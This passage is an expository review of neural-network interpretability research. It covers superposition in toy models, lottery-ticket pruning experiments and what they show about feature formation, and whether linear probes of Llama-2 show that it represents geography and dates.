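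The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network can give the dimension to one feature and drop the other, guessing the dropped feature's average value each time. Or it can store the two in opposite directions, as +1 and −1. Sharing causes errors only when both features are active, because they then partly cancel. Let p be the probability that a feature is active. If the two are equally important and independent, dropping one costs p/3 − p²/4 and sharing costs p²/3:

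| Share of inputs on which each feature is active | Loss from dropping one | Loss from sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |

Two features are better off sharing a dimension when each is active on fewer than 57 per cent of inputs. If one feature is ten times as important as the other, that limit falls to 16 per cent, because disturbing the important feature adds more error than representing the minor one removes. So a common, important feature gets its own dimension, a rare feature shares one, and an unimportant feature that is not rare enough is not represented. Elhage and colleagues trained ten small networks for each combination of importance and rarity and found sharp boundaries between these outcomes, as their calculation predicted.

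### Five features in two dimensions

The same trade-off produces more elaborate layouts when there are more features. Elhage and colleagues trained the network to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. When each was active on 20 per cent of inputs, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 10 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon.

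Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees. If the directions have length 1, each feature overlaps with its two neighbours by cos 72° = 0.31 and with the two far features by cos 144° = −0.81. Call the features A to E in order around the pentagon. If only A is active, with value 1, and the biases are zero, the network recovers

| A | B | C | D | E |
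|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |

The ReLU removes the large negative overlaps with C and D but leaves small false signals for B and E. A negative bias can remove these too if the directions are slightly longer, but then the outputs for moderate values of A are too low. In practice, training produces a compromise between these two errors.

When two features are active at once, the errors can be much worse. If only A and C are active, the network recovers each at 0.19 and the inactive B at 0.62, because the sum of A's and C's directions points along B's. However, if the features are independent and each is active on 5 per cent of inputs, two or more are active on only 2.3 per cent of inputs. If each were active half the time, this would happen on 81 per cent of inputs, which would make the pentagon useless.

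Elhage and colleagues also measure how much of a dimension a feature has to itself. They divide the squared length of its direction by the sum of its squared overlaps with all features, including itself. For each feature in the pentagon, this gives 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or two-fifths of a dimension. A feature in an opposite pair has half a dimension, and one that overlaps with no other feature has a whole dimension. The researchers suspect that these neat fractions are partly peculiar to their toy model. Real layers have far more dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so features in real layers can overlap by much less than 0.31.

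The network above has no ReLU in its middle layer, so its individual dimensions have no meaning of their own. When Elhage and colleagues added one, features began to line up with neurons. Some networks had both neurons with one feature and neurons with several, and Gurnee and colleagues found the same mix in Pythia. The sums of neurons for phrases like "social security" are good evidence for superposition in real language models. Gurnee and colleagues also found that neurons in the first quarter of the layers tend to combine large input weights with strongly negative biases, which is the pattern needed to filter out interference. This evidence is less direct, since the pattern could have other causes.

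### Would a large enough network give each feature its own neuron?

In the toy model, a network with at least as many dimensions as features can store each feature separately. Elhage and colleagues built on this idea in their favoured definition of a feature as anything a sufficiently large network reliably represents with a dedicated neuron. By this definition, a mixed neuron in a small network stands for several real features that a larger network would represent with separate neurons.

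The definition is hard to test because "sufficiently large" has no fixed meaning. If a property shares its neurons with other properties in a model with seven billion parameters, a defender of the definition can always say that the model is too small. To test the definition fairly, researchers would have to choose a property, a range of model sizes and a standard of selectivity in advance, then train several models of each size. A dedicated neuron that appeared at one size and vanished at a larger one would count against calling the property a feature.

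Evidence from Pythia suggests that single neurons come to represent some properties as models grow, which fits the definition. But if a larger model has several narrower neurons in place of a small model's neuron for capital letters, "capital letters" is a feature of the small model and not of the larger one. An even larger model might split the narrower features again, so there may be no fixed list of features. The definition also requires these neurons to form reliably, which is hard to judge from Gurnee and colleagues' study because it covered only one training run per model size.

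### When features occur together

The calculations above assumed that features are active independently of one another, which is rarely true of words. If two features are never active together, the overlap between them can't cause an error. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) accounts for this in its measure of interference. For features that are either on or off and have directions of length 1, interference is the overlap multiplied by the probability that both are active. Two neighbours in the pentagon, each active on 5 per cent of inputs, have an interference of 0.0008 if they are independent, 0.015 if they are always active together, and zero if they never are.

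Compound words are close to the last case. Only one pair of words can end at any position in a text, so "social security" and "prime factors" never end at the same position, and the same neurons can represent both without interference.

In the toy model, Elhage and colleagues found that features which never occur together tend to take opposite directions. Features that always occur together tend to lie at right angles if there is room. When there isn't enough room, as with three such pairs in two dimensions, the members of each pair lie side by side. If the features are also common, the two merge into one direction that stores their average but not the difference between them.

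This seems to conflict with word embeddings, where words that occur together usually lie close to each other. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, investigated this by training the same kind of network on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage, and the network had to recover the list from fewer dimensions.

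They found that overlap can help. Suppose two words always appear together, and the network represents both with the same direction, each with squared length ½. When the words appear, each receives ½ from itself and ½ from the other, so the network recovers both at 1. The squared lengths add up to 1, whereas separate directions would need a total of 2. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, therefore favours the shared direction. The drawback is that when only one of the words appears, the network outputs ½ for both.

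The trained network relies on surrounding words to recover "Beatles". It hardly recovers the word when nothing else is in the input, but the surrounding words improve recovery in 81 per cent of the test passages that contain it. Similar words help because their representations overlap with that of "Beatles". A negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false signal that this overlap produces when similar words appear without "Beatles".

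Whether related words cluster depends on how many dimensions are available. With 200 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found clear clusters of verbs, names and sports terms. With 800, the clusters were weaker, but weight decay restored them. They also varied the number of dimensions in a network with 12 artificial features whose correlations form a circle. The features' directions formed a circle with fewer than six dimensions, lay in opposite pairs with six to ten, and were at right angles to each other with twelve.

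Elhage and colleagues may have found a different preference because their correlated features came in separate pairs. The difference between the two features in a pair varied a good deal, so merging them lost information. In real text, a few broad patterns such as topic account for much of the variation, and a network can store those patterns efficiently by giving related words overlapping representations. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes incidental interference from interference that reflects structure in the data. When overlap reflects such structure, treating each direction as an independent feature discards part of what the network has stored.

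Correlations between inputs also make the layout of features more predictable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports how closely the angles between class directions agreed across ten training runs. For six classes in two dimensions, the average correlation between runs was 0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated, 0.47 when they were correlated in pairs, and 0.92 when they were all correlated. For 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the averages were 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80. Co-occurrence can therefore determine which features share space, as well as how much they share.

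All these networks are simpler than a language model. Prieto and colleagues treat each word as one feature and ignore word order. They also have no complete theory of when a network will use overlap or filter it out.

### From two directions to a whole layer

Prieto and colleagues also give one of the clearest examples of a concentrated feature. They trained a small network to judge the relative positions of US cities, such as that Seattle is north-west of Denver. No pair of cities appeared twice, so the network could not have learned the cities' layout from co-occurrence. Using linear probes, the researchers found two directions that track the cities' coordinates. Accuracy fell only from 97.9 to 93.2 per cent when they kept those directions and replaced everything else with its average, but it fell to 22.4 per cent when they removed only those directions.

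The map is concentrated in a stricter sense than the French feature in the largest Pythia model. Its two directions are nearly sufficient for the task, and the network performs poorly without them. A probe can detect French from a single neuron, but removing that neuron barely affects the model's performance. However, the map comes from a small network with one task, and a language model has many more ways to carry the same information.

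Features can also extend over many layers. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) extracted 10,000 features from the last layer before the output in a ResNet50 and tried to decode each from earlier layers. They chose that number, which is about five times the layer's number of neurons, so it doesn't show how many features the network has. Simple features such as colours could be decoded throughout the network, partly because connections that skip layers carry them forward unchanged. The most complex features, such as whiskers and insect legs, could be decoded only near the end.

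The evidence therefore suggests that some features are more concentrated than others. One neuron can be enough to detect the language of a passage, a few mixed neurons can identify a phrase, and two directions can hold nearly all the information that a small network needs about a map. Information about broad classes of image is spread so widely that a random fifth of a layer is enough to identify them. The claim that a feature is held in one neuron and nowhere else in a whole language model has the least support, because probes can't establish it and the removal experiments in the largest Pythia model count against it.

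## What do lottery-ticket experiments show about features?

Lottery-ticket experiments delete parts of a trained network, reset the remaining weights to their starting values, and train it again. This tests what the network needed in order to learn, whereas switching off a neuron in a trained network tests whether the network still needs it. Lottery-ticket results suggest that larger networks might form features more reliably because they start with more random weights, so some of those weights are more likely to be close to a useful feature already.

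### Training, pruning and rewinding

Engineers can often delete more than 90 per cent of a trained network's weights, a step called pruning, without losing accuracy. But the smaller network usually trains badly from new random weights. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that it can train well if each remaining weight starts from its original random value.

Let θ₀ be the full network's starting weights and m a mask of ones and zeros. Suppose the full network reaches its lowest loss on held-out data at step j, with test accuracy a, and the masked network, trained from m ⊙ θ₀, reaches its lowest loss at step j′, with test accuracy a′. Frankle and Carbin's hypothesis is that some mask keeps only a small share of the weights and gives j′ ≤ j and a′ ≥ a. They call such a masked network a winning ticket.

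They searched for winning tickets as follows:

1. Give the network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Set the smallest remaining weights in each layer to zero, and record this in the mask.
4. Rewind the other weights to their saved starting values.
5. Train the smaller network with the mask fixed, then repeat from step 3.

The first experiment in "The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" used a network with about 266,000 weights to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images. Each round of pruning removed 20 per cent of the remaining weights, or 10 per cent in the output layer. After seven rounds, about 56,000 weights remained, or 21.1 per cent. This smaller network reached its lowest validation loss 38 per cent sooner than the full network and had higher test accuracy. Accuracy peaked with 13.5 per cent of the weights, at just over 0.3 percentage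 points above the full network. With 3.6 per cent, accuracy fell back to the full network's level.

The gains were larger in three small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR10. The best tickets learned 2.5 to 3.5 times as fast as the full networks, and accuracy rose by up to 3.5 percentage points. Pruning in one round also produced winning tickets, but pruning over several rounds produced smaller ones.

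### Does the luck lie in the weights or the mask?

As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the mask but drew new random weights. The original starting values mattered a good deal in the MNIST network. With 21 per cent of its weights left, the network reached its lowest validation loss 2.51 times faster from the original values than from new ones, and its accuracy was half a percentage point higher. Accuracy fell below the full network's when 21.1 per cent of the weights remained if they started from new values, but only at 2.9 per cent if they started from the original ones. In two of the convolutional networks, though, moderate pruning did not hurt accuracy at first even with new random weights, and sometimes improved it, so the mask was useful by itself.

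Later work gave the starting values a smaller role. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) reports that Frankle and colleagues (2020) and others found winning tickets in larger networks, including transformers, by rewinding the weights to their values after some training instead of to the start. *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (Redman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives about 1 per cent of the way through training as a common choice. In Pythia, that would be around step 1,400, when the model has learned much about pairs of tokens and has begun to form sparse features. A ticket rewound to that point would owe some of its success to early training as well as to lucky starting values.

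The mask also contains information from training, because the experimenter chooses it by looking at the trained weights. Recording which 21.1 per cent of 266,000 weights to keep takes about 198,000 bits, so the mask could hold a lot of information about handwritten digits. In 2019, Zhou and colleagues showed that a suitable mask can make an untrained network perform better than chance. As *Concept-Monitor* (Khan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) summarises their explanation, pruning tends to remove weights that training would have moved towards zero, so applying the mask to the starting weights already makes some of the changes that training would make.

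In a stronger version of the hypothesis, the weights are never trained. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) describes the main results. Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) searched an untrained image classifier, a Wide ResNet-50, for subnetworks and found one that matched the performance of a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Malach and colleagues (2020) proved that a sufficiently large random network contains a subnetwork that approximates any given target network.

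An example with a single weight shows why it is plausible that deleting weights from a large random network could approximate a target network. Suppose the target has a weight of 0.30, and the random network offers 500 candidates for it, drawn evenly between −1 and 1. The chance that at least one of them lies within 0.01 of 0.30 is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3 per cent. Deleting the other 499 then gives almost the right weight without any training. Doing this for every weight requires a random network much larger than the target, but with one that large it is likely to work.

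Pruning a random network to match a target does not show that the random network already had the target's features, because the mask, which selects the weights to keep, can supply them. Similarly, a person can spell "mustard" by deleting letters from a long random string, but the word comes from their choice of deletions. Chang and Bergen faced the same problem when masks on random networks partly reproduced bigram predictions. Researchers have to separate the mask's contribution from that of the starting weights before crediting those weights with a feature.

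### Tickets in language models

The evidence from large language models is thinner. Redman and colleagues cite successful uses of the method on language tasks, but note that it can be hard to make large language models sparse this way. Each round of pruning also requires training the network again, and *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) describes the standard search with rewinding as computationally prohibitive. It adds that quicker methods, which prune before training, lose accuracy and fail basic sanity checks.

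Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, took pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and trained them further by reinforcement learning, on tasks such as mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. In each run they trained only a random 1 per cent of the weights. For nearly all of the 20 random subsets they tried, this worked at least as well as training every weight. Any two subsets overlapped only as much as chance predicts. Performance held up down to about 0.05 per cent of the weights and fell sharply at 0.01 per cent.

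Training a random 1 per cent of the weights doesn't test the original lottery-ticket hypothesis, because the other 99 per cent kept their pretrained values, and the model kept whatever features pretraining had given it. Adewuyi and colleagues suggest that random masks work because only a few directions of change in the weights affect the model's behavior, about 44 in one of their tests, and almost any large set of weights can produce those changes. Their theory requires more than 44 trainable weights, but it doesn't explain why performance drops at around 49,000. The masked runs also used much higher learning rates and collapsed more often.

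If anything, the result makes the winning-ticket metaphor less apt for this stage, because almost every subnetwork counts as a winner. None of these experiments starts from random weights and finds a small subnetwork that can be trained into a large language model.

### From lucky weights to lucky features

Frankle and Carbin also conjectured, without testing it, that training finds a well-initialised subset of the weights, and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more possible subsets. This applies to features only if we assume that a subset is well initialised because some of its neurons start out close to useful features.

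The arithmetic is then simple. If each neuron has an independent chance p of starting close enough to a given feature, a layer with r neurons contains at least one such neuron with probability

1 − (1 − p)^r

For p = 0.001, this is about 10 per cent with 100 neurons, 63 per cent with 1,000, and over 99.99 per cent with 10,000. Whether starting close to a feature makes a difference depends on how the network learns, which the formula doesn't account for.

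In modular addition, it makes a large difference. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons to add numbers on a clock with 23 hours, so that 20 + 5 gives 2. After training, the input and output weights of each neuron follow waves around the clock:

input weight for number j = α cos(ωj + φ)

output weight for number j = β cos(ωj + ψ)

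Both waves have the same frequency ω, and ψ is twice φ. It is easier to see why the doubling helps if we replace ReLU with squaring, as He and colleagues do in their theory. For inputs x and y, the square of the summed input waves contains the term cos(ω(x + y) + 2φ). An output wave with phase 2φ lines up with this term when the answer is x + y. A single neuron's signal is noisy, but neurons with evenly spread phases cancel one another's noise.

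Before training, each neuron's random weights contain a mixture of all 11 possible frequencies. He and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that one frequency comes to dominate each neuron because it grows exponentially faster than the others. This is the frequency that starts with a large amplitude and with its output phase close to twice its input phase. In their experiment, every neuron ended up with one frequency, and together the 512 neurons covered all 11.

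The frequency each neuron learns is therefore a matter of chance, but a wide enough network almost certainly covers all 11. If every frequency were equally likely to win in each neuron, a network with 20 neurons would miss 1.6 of the 11 frequencies on average. With 512 neurons, the chance of missing any is negligible. He et al. call this a lottery ticket mechanism, though the tickets are frequencies within a neuron and there is no mask.

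### Width as a parallel search

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Deep Feature Learning*, studied a task where almost all the difficulty is in finding the right feature. The task is like having a light bulb and n switches, only k of which affect it. Flipping any one of those k always changes whether the bulb is on. The network is trained on random switch settings and the resulting state of the bulb, and has to learn which switches matter. Any group of fewer than k switches gives no information about the bulb, so the data look like noise until the network uses the right k switches together.

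Edelman and colleagues proved that a network can make up for a shortage of examples by having more neurons. In one version of their proof, each neuron starts out connected to s randomly chosen switches. A neuron is lucky if those s include all k that matter. It then has to find the right k among s switches instead of among n, which takes fewer examples. A smaller s makes lucky neurons rarer but lets each of them learn from less data. With 100 switches, of which 4 matter, the trade-off looks roughly like this:

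| Switches per neuron at the start | Chance that a neuron is lucky | Neurons for a 99% chance of a lucky one | Relative number of examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 17 | 76 | 125 |
| 10 | 1 in 18,700 | 86,000 | 1 |

The last column comes from the proof's formula, in which the number of examples grows with s^(k−1). The connections are only a starting point, and all the weights can change during training. Width acts as a parallel search because each neuron begins training from a different starting point.

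To test the idea, Edelman and colleagues trained about 200,000 networks with 10 to 100,000 neurons on 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often and needed fewer examples and training steps. Ordinary random starting weights gave similar results to the sparse starting weights used in the proof. Width also almost always helped on 16 real classification tasks with tabular data. These results are weaker evidence for the search itself, because nobody knows which features those tasks require and width could help for other reasons.

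A feature that comes from pair counts may not need a lucky starting value. In the theory of word embeddings, every eigenmode with a positive eigenvalue grows from any small random start, and the starting value affects only the timing. In the four-word language, cutting the initial strength of the contrast between animals and finance to a tenth delays its halfway point from time 3.1 to 4.0. Parallel search matters when a neuron gets little guidance from the data until it is close to the answer, which is when pair counts are uninformative.

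### Looking inside pruned networks

Khan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR10 in eight stages, each time pruning 40 per cent of the remaining weights and resetting the rest to their initial values. Before retraining, they compared each neuron's responses to a set of images with the responses expected for words such as "red" or "striped". They counted a neuron as interpretable if it matched some word closely enough.

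The share of interpretable neurons in the last block of layers rose as pruning went on, although the remaining weights kept their random starting values. Some neurons that matched no word after the first pruning stage matched one after the fourth, and the only change was that more weights were zero. Most of the new matches were simple properties such as colours, while the number of neurons for textures fell.

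This is direct evidence that a mask can produce features in an untrained network. But the features are much simpler than "dog" or "car", and a neuron may respond to a colour just because it has few inputs left to combine. Random masks that keep the same number of weights would show how much of the effect comes from sparsity alone. The later networks were not quite winning tickets, since accuracy fell from 94.32 to 91.18 per cent over the eight stages.

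What happens to features after retraining is less clear. A 2019 study by Frankle and Bau, cited by Khan and colleagues, found that pruning did not affect a network's interpretability until accuracy dropped substantially. Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023), in *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, seem to find the opposite. They pruned networks that classify birds and skin lesions, and used a simple classifier to estimate which visible attributes each network relied on. For the house sparrow, the top three before pruning were a grey breast, black upperparts and a brown main colour. With 23 per cent of the weights left, the grey breast remained, but a notched tail and a cone-shaped bill had replaced the other two.

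However, these pruned networks were no longer winning tickets. Accuracy on birds fell from 84.8 per cent in the full network to 48 per cent when about 28 per cent of the weights remained. The study therefore shows, unsurprisingly, that a network that has lost much of its accuracy relies on different attributes. The top three attributes for the house sparrow had already changed when 90 per cent of the weights remained, but many of the attributes are closely related, such as a grey breast and grey underparts, so small changes can easily reorder the top three.

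### Why pruning finds local patches

Redman and colleagues altered the training data, so they could say more about where a pruned network's features come from. They used networks in which every neuron in the first layer starts out connected to every pixel. Pellegrini and Biroli had already found that repeated pruning leaves many of these neurons connected to only a small patch of the image. Neurons in the visual cortex of mammals also respond to small patches, and engineers build the same arrangement into convolutional networks.

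To find out which statistics produce the patches, Redman and colleagues made an artificial version of their image set. It had the same average for each pixel and the same covariance for each pair of pixels, but no further structure involving three or more pixels. The artificial images look blurry, without sharp edges. When the researchers trained and pruned networks on them, the local patches did not appear.

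Pairwise correlations alone produce waves instead of patches. The principal components of the original images are waves that extend over the whole picture, like those that describe the months. Patches depend on edges, which involve many pixels at once.

Redman and colleagues measured the relevant structure by kurtosis, which for a neuron's total input λ with mean μ is

E[(λ − μ)⁴] / (E[(λ − μ)²])²

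A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and a distribution with a sharper peak and heavier tails has a higher one. Repeated pruning raised the kurtosis of the neurons' inputs more than pruning in one round did, while random pruning hardly changed it. The researchers also calculated how removing each single weight would change the kurtosis of its neuron's input. On average, the round in which the procedure pruned a weight was the first in which removing it would move the input further from a bell curve.

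This helps explain how pruning weights by size alone can uncover a feature. Training on images with edges determines which weights stay large, and each round of pruning then makes the neuron respond more selectively to those edges. The experiment used shallow networks and small images, and it reset the weights to their values from early in training rather than to their initial values.

### Features that can be read directly

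In most networks, researchers have to infer the features before they can ask whether a ticket preserves them. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, avoided this by training small networks to evaluate logical formulas such as

(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)

Each group in brackets is a clause, and the formula is true if at least one clause is true. A matrix C₀ mixes the variables before they reach the hidden layer, so the hidden layer's weights, W₁, look random even after training. Multiplying the two matrices gives

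C₁ = W₁C₀

which contains each neuron's effective weight on each original variable. In C₁, the features become visible as patterns of signs.

A neuron that adds evidence for the formula tends to have positive weights on all four variables of a clause. With a suitable bias, it responds only when all four are true. A neuron that adds evidence against the formula tends to have one positive and three negative weights on a clause. Bebchuk and Shavit call these patterns codes. The distance of a group of four weights from a code is the number of signs that would have to change to match it.

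In one illustrative run, the researchers trained the full network, made a mask from the largest quarter of the weights in W₁, and followed the usual procedure:

| State of the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full network after training | 0.978 |
| Trained weights with the mask, not retrained | 0.725 |
| Starting weights with the mask, untrained | 0.856 |
| Masked network after retraining | 0.963 |

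The third row is surprising because, after masking, the untrained starting weights were more accurate than the trained ones. Each entry in C₁ is a sum over many weights, so deleting some of them can change its sign. For example, if an entry is the sum of 0.5, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2, it equals −0.1, but if the mask keeps only the first weight, it becomes 0.5. In this run, the mask created many new codes in the starting weights this way. It also disrupted some of the trained network's codes, which had relied on the removed weights.

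These figures come from a single run. For averages over five random seeds and three kinds of mixing matrix, Bebchuk and Shavit compared networks with the same number of weights in the hidden layer, this time choosing the ticket's weights by their estimated effect on the loss:

| Hidden layer | Weights | Accuracy | Full network's codes recovered in the same neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 neurons, no mask | 256 | 0.707 | – |
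| 32 neurons, random mask | 256 | 0.736 | 20% |
| 32 neurons, ticket rewound to the start | 256 | 0.767 | 53% |
| 32 neurons, ticket rewound to epoch 10 | 256 | 0.769 | 54% |
| 32 neurons, no mask | 512 | 0.771 | 100% by definition |

Spreading 256 weights over more neurons improved accuracy even when the mask was random, as one would expect if extra neurons offer more places for a feature to form. Choosing the weights well raised accuracy further, almost to that of a network with twice as many weights.

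At the start, 37 per cent of all possible places were within one sign of a code in both the ticket and the randomly masked network. But the ticket had more of these near-codes in the places where the full network eventually had codes. With the ticket's mask on the starting weights, 67 per cent of those places were within one sign of the final code, compared with 46 per cent with the random mask and 59 per cent with no mask. Some of the ticket's head start was therefore already in the random starting weights, and some came from the mask.

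When a neuron started close to codes for many clauses, it often developed only some of them during training, because features that share a neuron interfere with one another, as in superposition. In the illustrative run, one neuron would have ended up with codes for four clauses, but during retraining one of those codes formed in a less crowded neuron instead. The retrained network often had a code for the same clause as the full network, but in a different neuron. Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that a ticket preserves a family of compatible places where features can form, and that several different masks can preserve the same family.

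They then used this idea to predict tickets, with masks based on how close the effective weights were to codes or how fast they were approaching those codes. These masks recovered more of the exact codes than standard methods that rank individual weights or gradients, but were only slightly more accurate than choosing the largest weights partway through training. In networks with 128 or 256 hidden neurons, all the methods did nearly equally well.

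Bebchuk and Shavit restrict their claims to this kind of toy network and don't expect its patterns of signs to occur in other architectures. Researchers using the method also have to know in advance which features the task needs. For a language model, they would have to estimate the features first, perhaps with a sparse autoencoder, and any errors in that estimate would affect the ticket.

### Frankle's doubts

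Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, accept that winning tickets exist but question how useful it is to explain them. Researchers usually have to train the full network before they can find a ticket, so the ticket saves no training. The procedure is also sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and current hardware may not run much faster when the zeroed weights are scattered through the network. They quote a 2023 interview in which Frankle said, "I really don't think people should be working on lottery tickets", though he added that the original paper still had lessons for how to do research.

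These doubts are mostly about usefulness, and a phenomenon with no practical use can still be evidence about how networks learn. Jeffares and van der Schaar themselves recommend using such phenomena to test broader theories. The sensitivity to training settings is the more serious problem for the theory that width provides more candidate features. If changing the learning rate determines whether a ticket wins, then whether a ticket is well initialised depends on the learning rate as well as the starting weights.

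### Why co-occurrence and concepts need separate evidence

Lottery-ticket experiments give some evidence that larger networks form features more reliably. The best evidence comes from modular addition and the switch task, where researchers know which features the network needs and can calculate how often a neuron will start near one of them. We don't yet know whether wider language models also form features more reliably, and the answer may differ between features that follow from pair counts and features that combine several words.

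The hypothesis is about starting weights and masks, not where the structure in the data comes from, so it would apply equally to networks trained on handwritten digits, photographs or logical formulas. Experiments that do identify the relevant statistics suggest they are not pairwise. In the switch task with three or more switches, every pair is uninformative, and the local patches disappear when the images keep only their averages and pairwise correlations.

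In lottery-ticket experiments, a subnetwork counts as a winning ticket if it matches the full network's accuracy when trained on its own. Two of Bebchuk and Shavit's networks can reach similar accuracy with quite different codes, so matching accuracy doesn't guarantee that a ticket has the same features as the full network. It is even weaker evidence that the network uses those features as concepts, to think about things.

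A more informative experiment would train small language models of several widths on the same text, with several random initialisations for each width, and record how often a chosen feature forms. Researchers could then prune and rewind each model, check whether the feature returns, and compare the result with that from random masks of the same size. Repeating this on text with altered word counts would show whether the feature depends on co-occurrence, a favourable initialisation, or both.

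## Does decoding a property show that the model represents it?

Researchers usually look for a feature by training a probe, and the best-known results for language models concern maps and dates. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama-2 models the names of places, people, artworks and news stories. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or the date. They scored the probes by

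R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. On names left out of the probes' training, the smallest and largest models gave these scores:

| Names | Property | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | Llama-2, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | Coordinates | 0.881 | 0.911 |
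| Places in the United States | Coordinates | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | Coordinates | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | Year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | Release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | Publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have the "basic ingredients of a world model" and haven't just learned a huge collection of superficial statistics.

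They also pointed out that a probe could produce what looks like a map from a model that had one direction for each country and no other geographical information. The probe could weight each country's direction by that country's latitude, which would place every town at the centre of its country. The geometry would then have come from the probe's training labels.

To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training. They measured the error for each town as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to the town's true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing would give 0.5. In the largest model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the town's country was left out. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak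 evidence, because features for larger regions could produce the same result. For example, if a model had a feature for West Africa, a probe that had never seen Ghana could still place it near its neighbours.

### Four claims about one probe

People have drawn at least four conclusions from probes like these. For the latitude of Marseille, they are:

1. The information is present. Anyone with the model's activation for "Marseille" can work out roughly how far north the city is.
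2. It is more than word association supplies. The activation gives a better answer than a vector that records only which words "Marseille" appears with.
3. The model uses it. Changing that part of the activation changes the output.
4. The model uses it as information about latitude. If we edit the activation to move Marseille north, the model's answers about its climate, its distance from Oslo and the length of its winter days all change to match.

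A good probe score shows only that the information is present, and much of the later work only adds evidence for that claim. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) ordered news from 2020 to 2025 by the position of each day's embedding along a line from early days to late ones. They present their results as further evidence of representations that reflect the real world. But vocabulary alone could put many of the days in order, since words like "lockdown" were much more common in 2020 than in 2025.

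Evidence that a model uses information doesn't show where the information came from. A model could rely heavily on a map it learned entirely from word associations.

### What word vectors already supply

Word counts contain enough information to arrange the US states as a map, so we should expect word vectors to encode some geographic information. In 2009 Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities from patterns of word use. In 2021 Liétard and colleagues found that the early language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 predicted city coordinates no better than word2vec. Gurnee and Tegmark thought that this study covered too few cities and used models that were too small (at most 345 million parameters) to settle the question, but they didn't test word vectors on their own data.

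Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the Llama-2 probing experiment with static word embeddings in place of the model's activations. He used the same 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, the same division into training and test items, and the same kind of linear probe. He represented each name by averaging the vectors of its words, so "Caspian Sea" was the average of "caspian" and "sea", and no network processed the name.

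| Representation | Places, R² | Year of death, R² |
|---|---|---|
| Static embeddings (three kinds) | 0.50–0.59 | 0.42–0.57 |
| Llama-2 (three sizes) | 0.88–0.91 | 0.79–0.84 |

Averaged word vectors account for about half of the variation. This is partly because the names of places further east lie closer to words in British spelling, such as "learnt" and "organising", while those further west lie closer to "ucla" and "purdue". These words are clues to a place's longitude, although none of them refers to longitude directly.

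The same clues are available inside Llama-2 before it has done any processing. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes began at the model's first layer. Barenholtz trained one on the layer below, which holds only the embedding of the name's last token, often only part of a word. This probe reached an R² of 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude.

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to guard against a different error. The experimenter gives words arbitrary labels and trains a probe to predict them. The probe can do this only by memorising, so a high score suggests that it is too flexible. A probe could pass this check and still depend entirely on word associations, because these are real patterns in the data. Comparing its score with that of a probe trained on static embeddings tests for this dependence.

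### Sorting into groups and ordering within them

Llama-2 still does much better than the averaged word vectors, and Barenholtz asked what the extra accuracy consists of. A high R² can be misleading here. Suppose four people died in 1510, 1590, 1810 and 1890. Their average is 1700, and the squared distances from it add up to 96,400. A probe that recovers only the century would predict 1550 for the first two and 1850 for the others. Each prediction is off by 40 years, so the squared errors add up to 6,400 and R² is 0.93, even though the predictions don't show who died first within either century.

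The effect is stronger in the real data, which cover almost 2,800 years. Guessing the average year for each person's true century gives an R² of 1.00 to two decimal places. Guessing the average coordinates for each place's true country gives 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Both methods give higher R² values than decoding from Llama-2.

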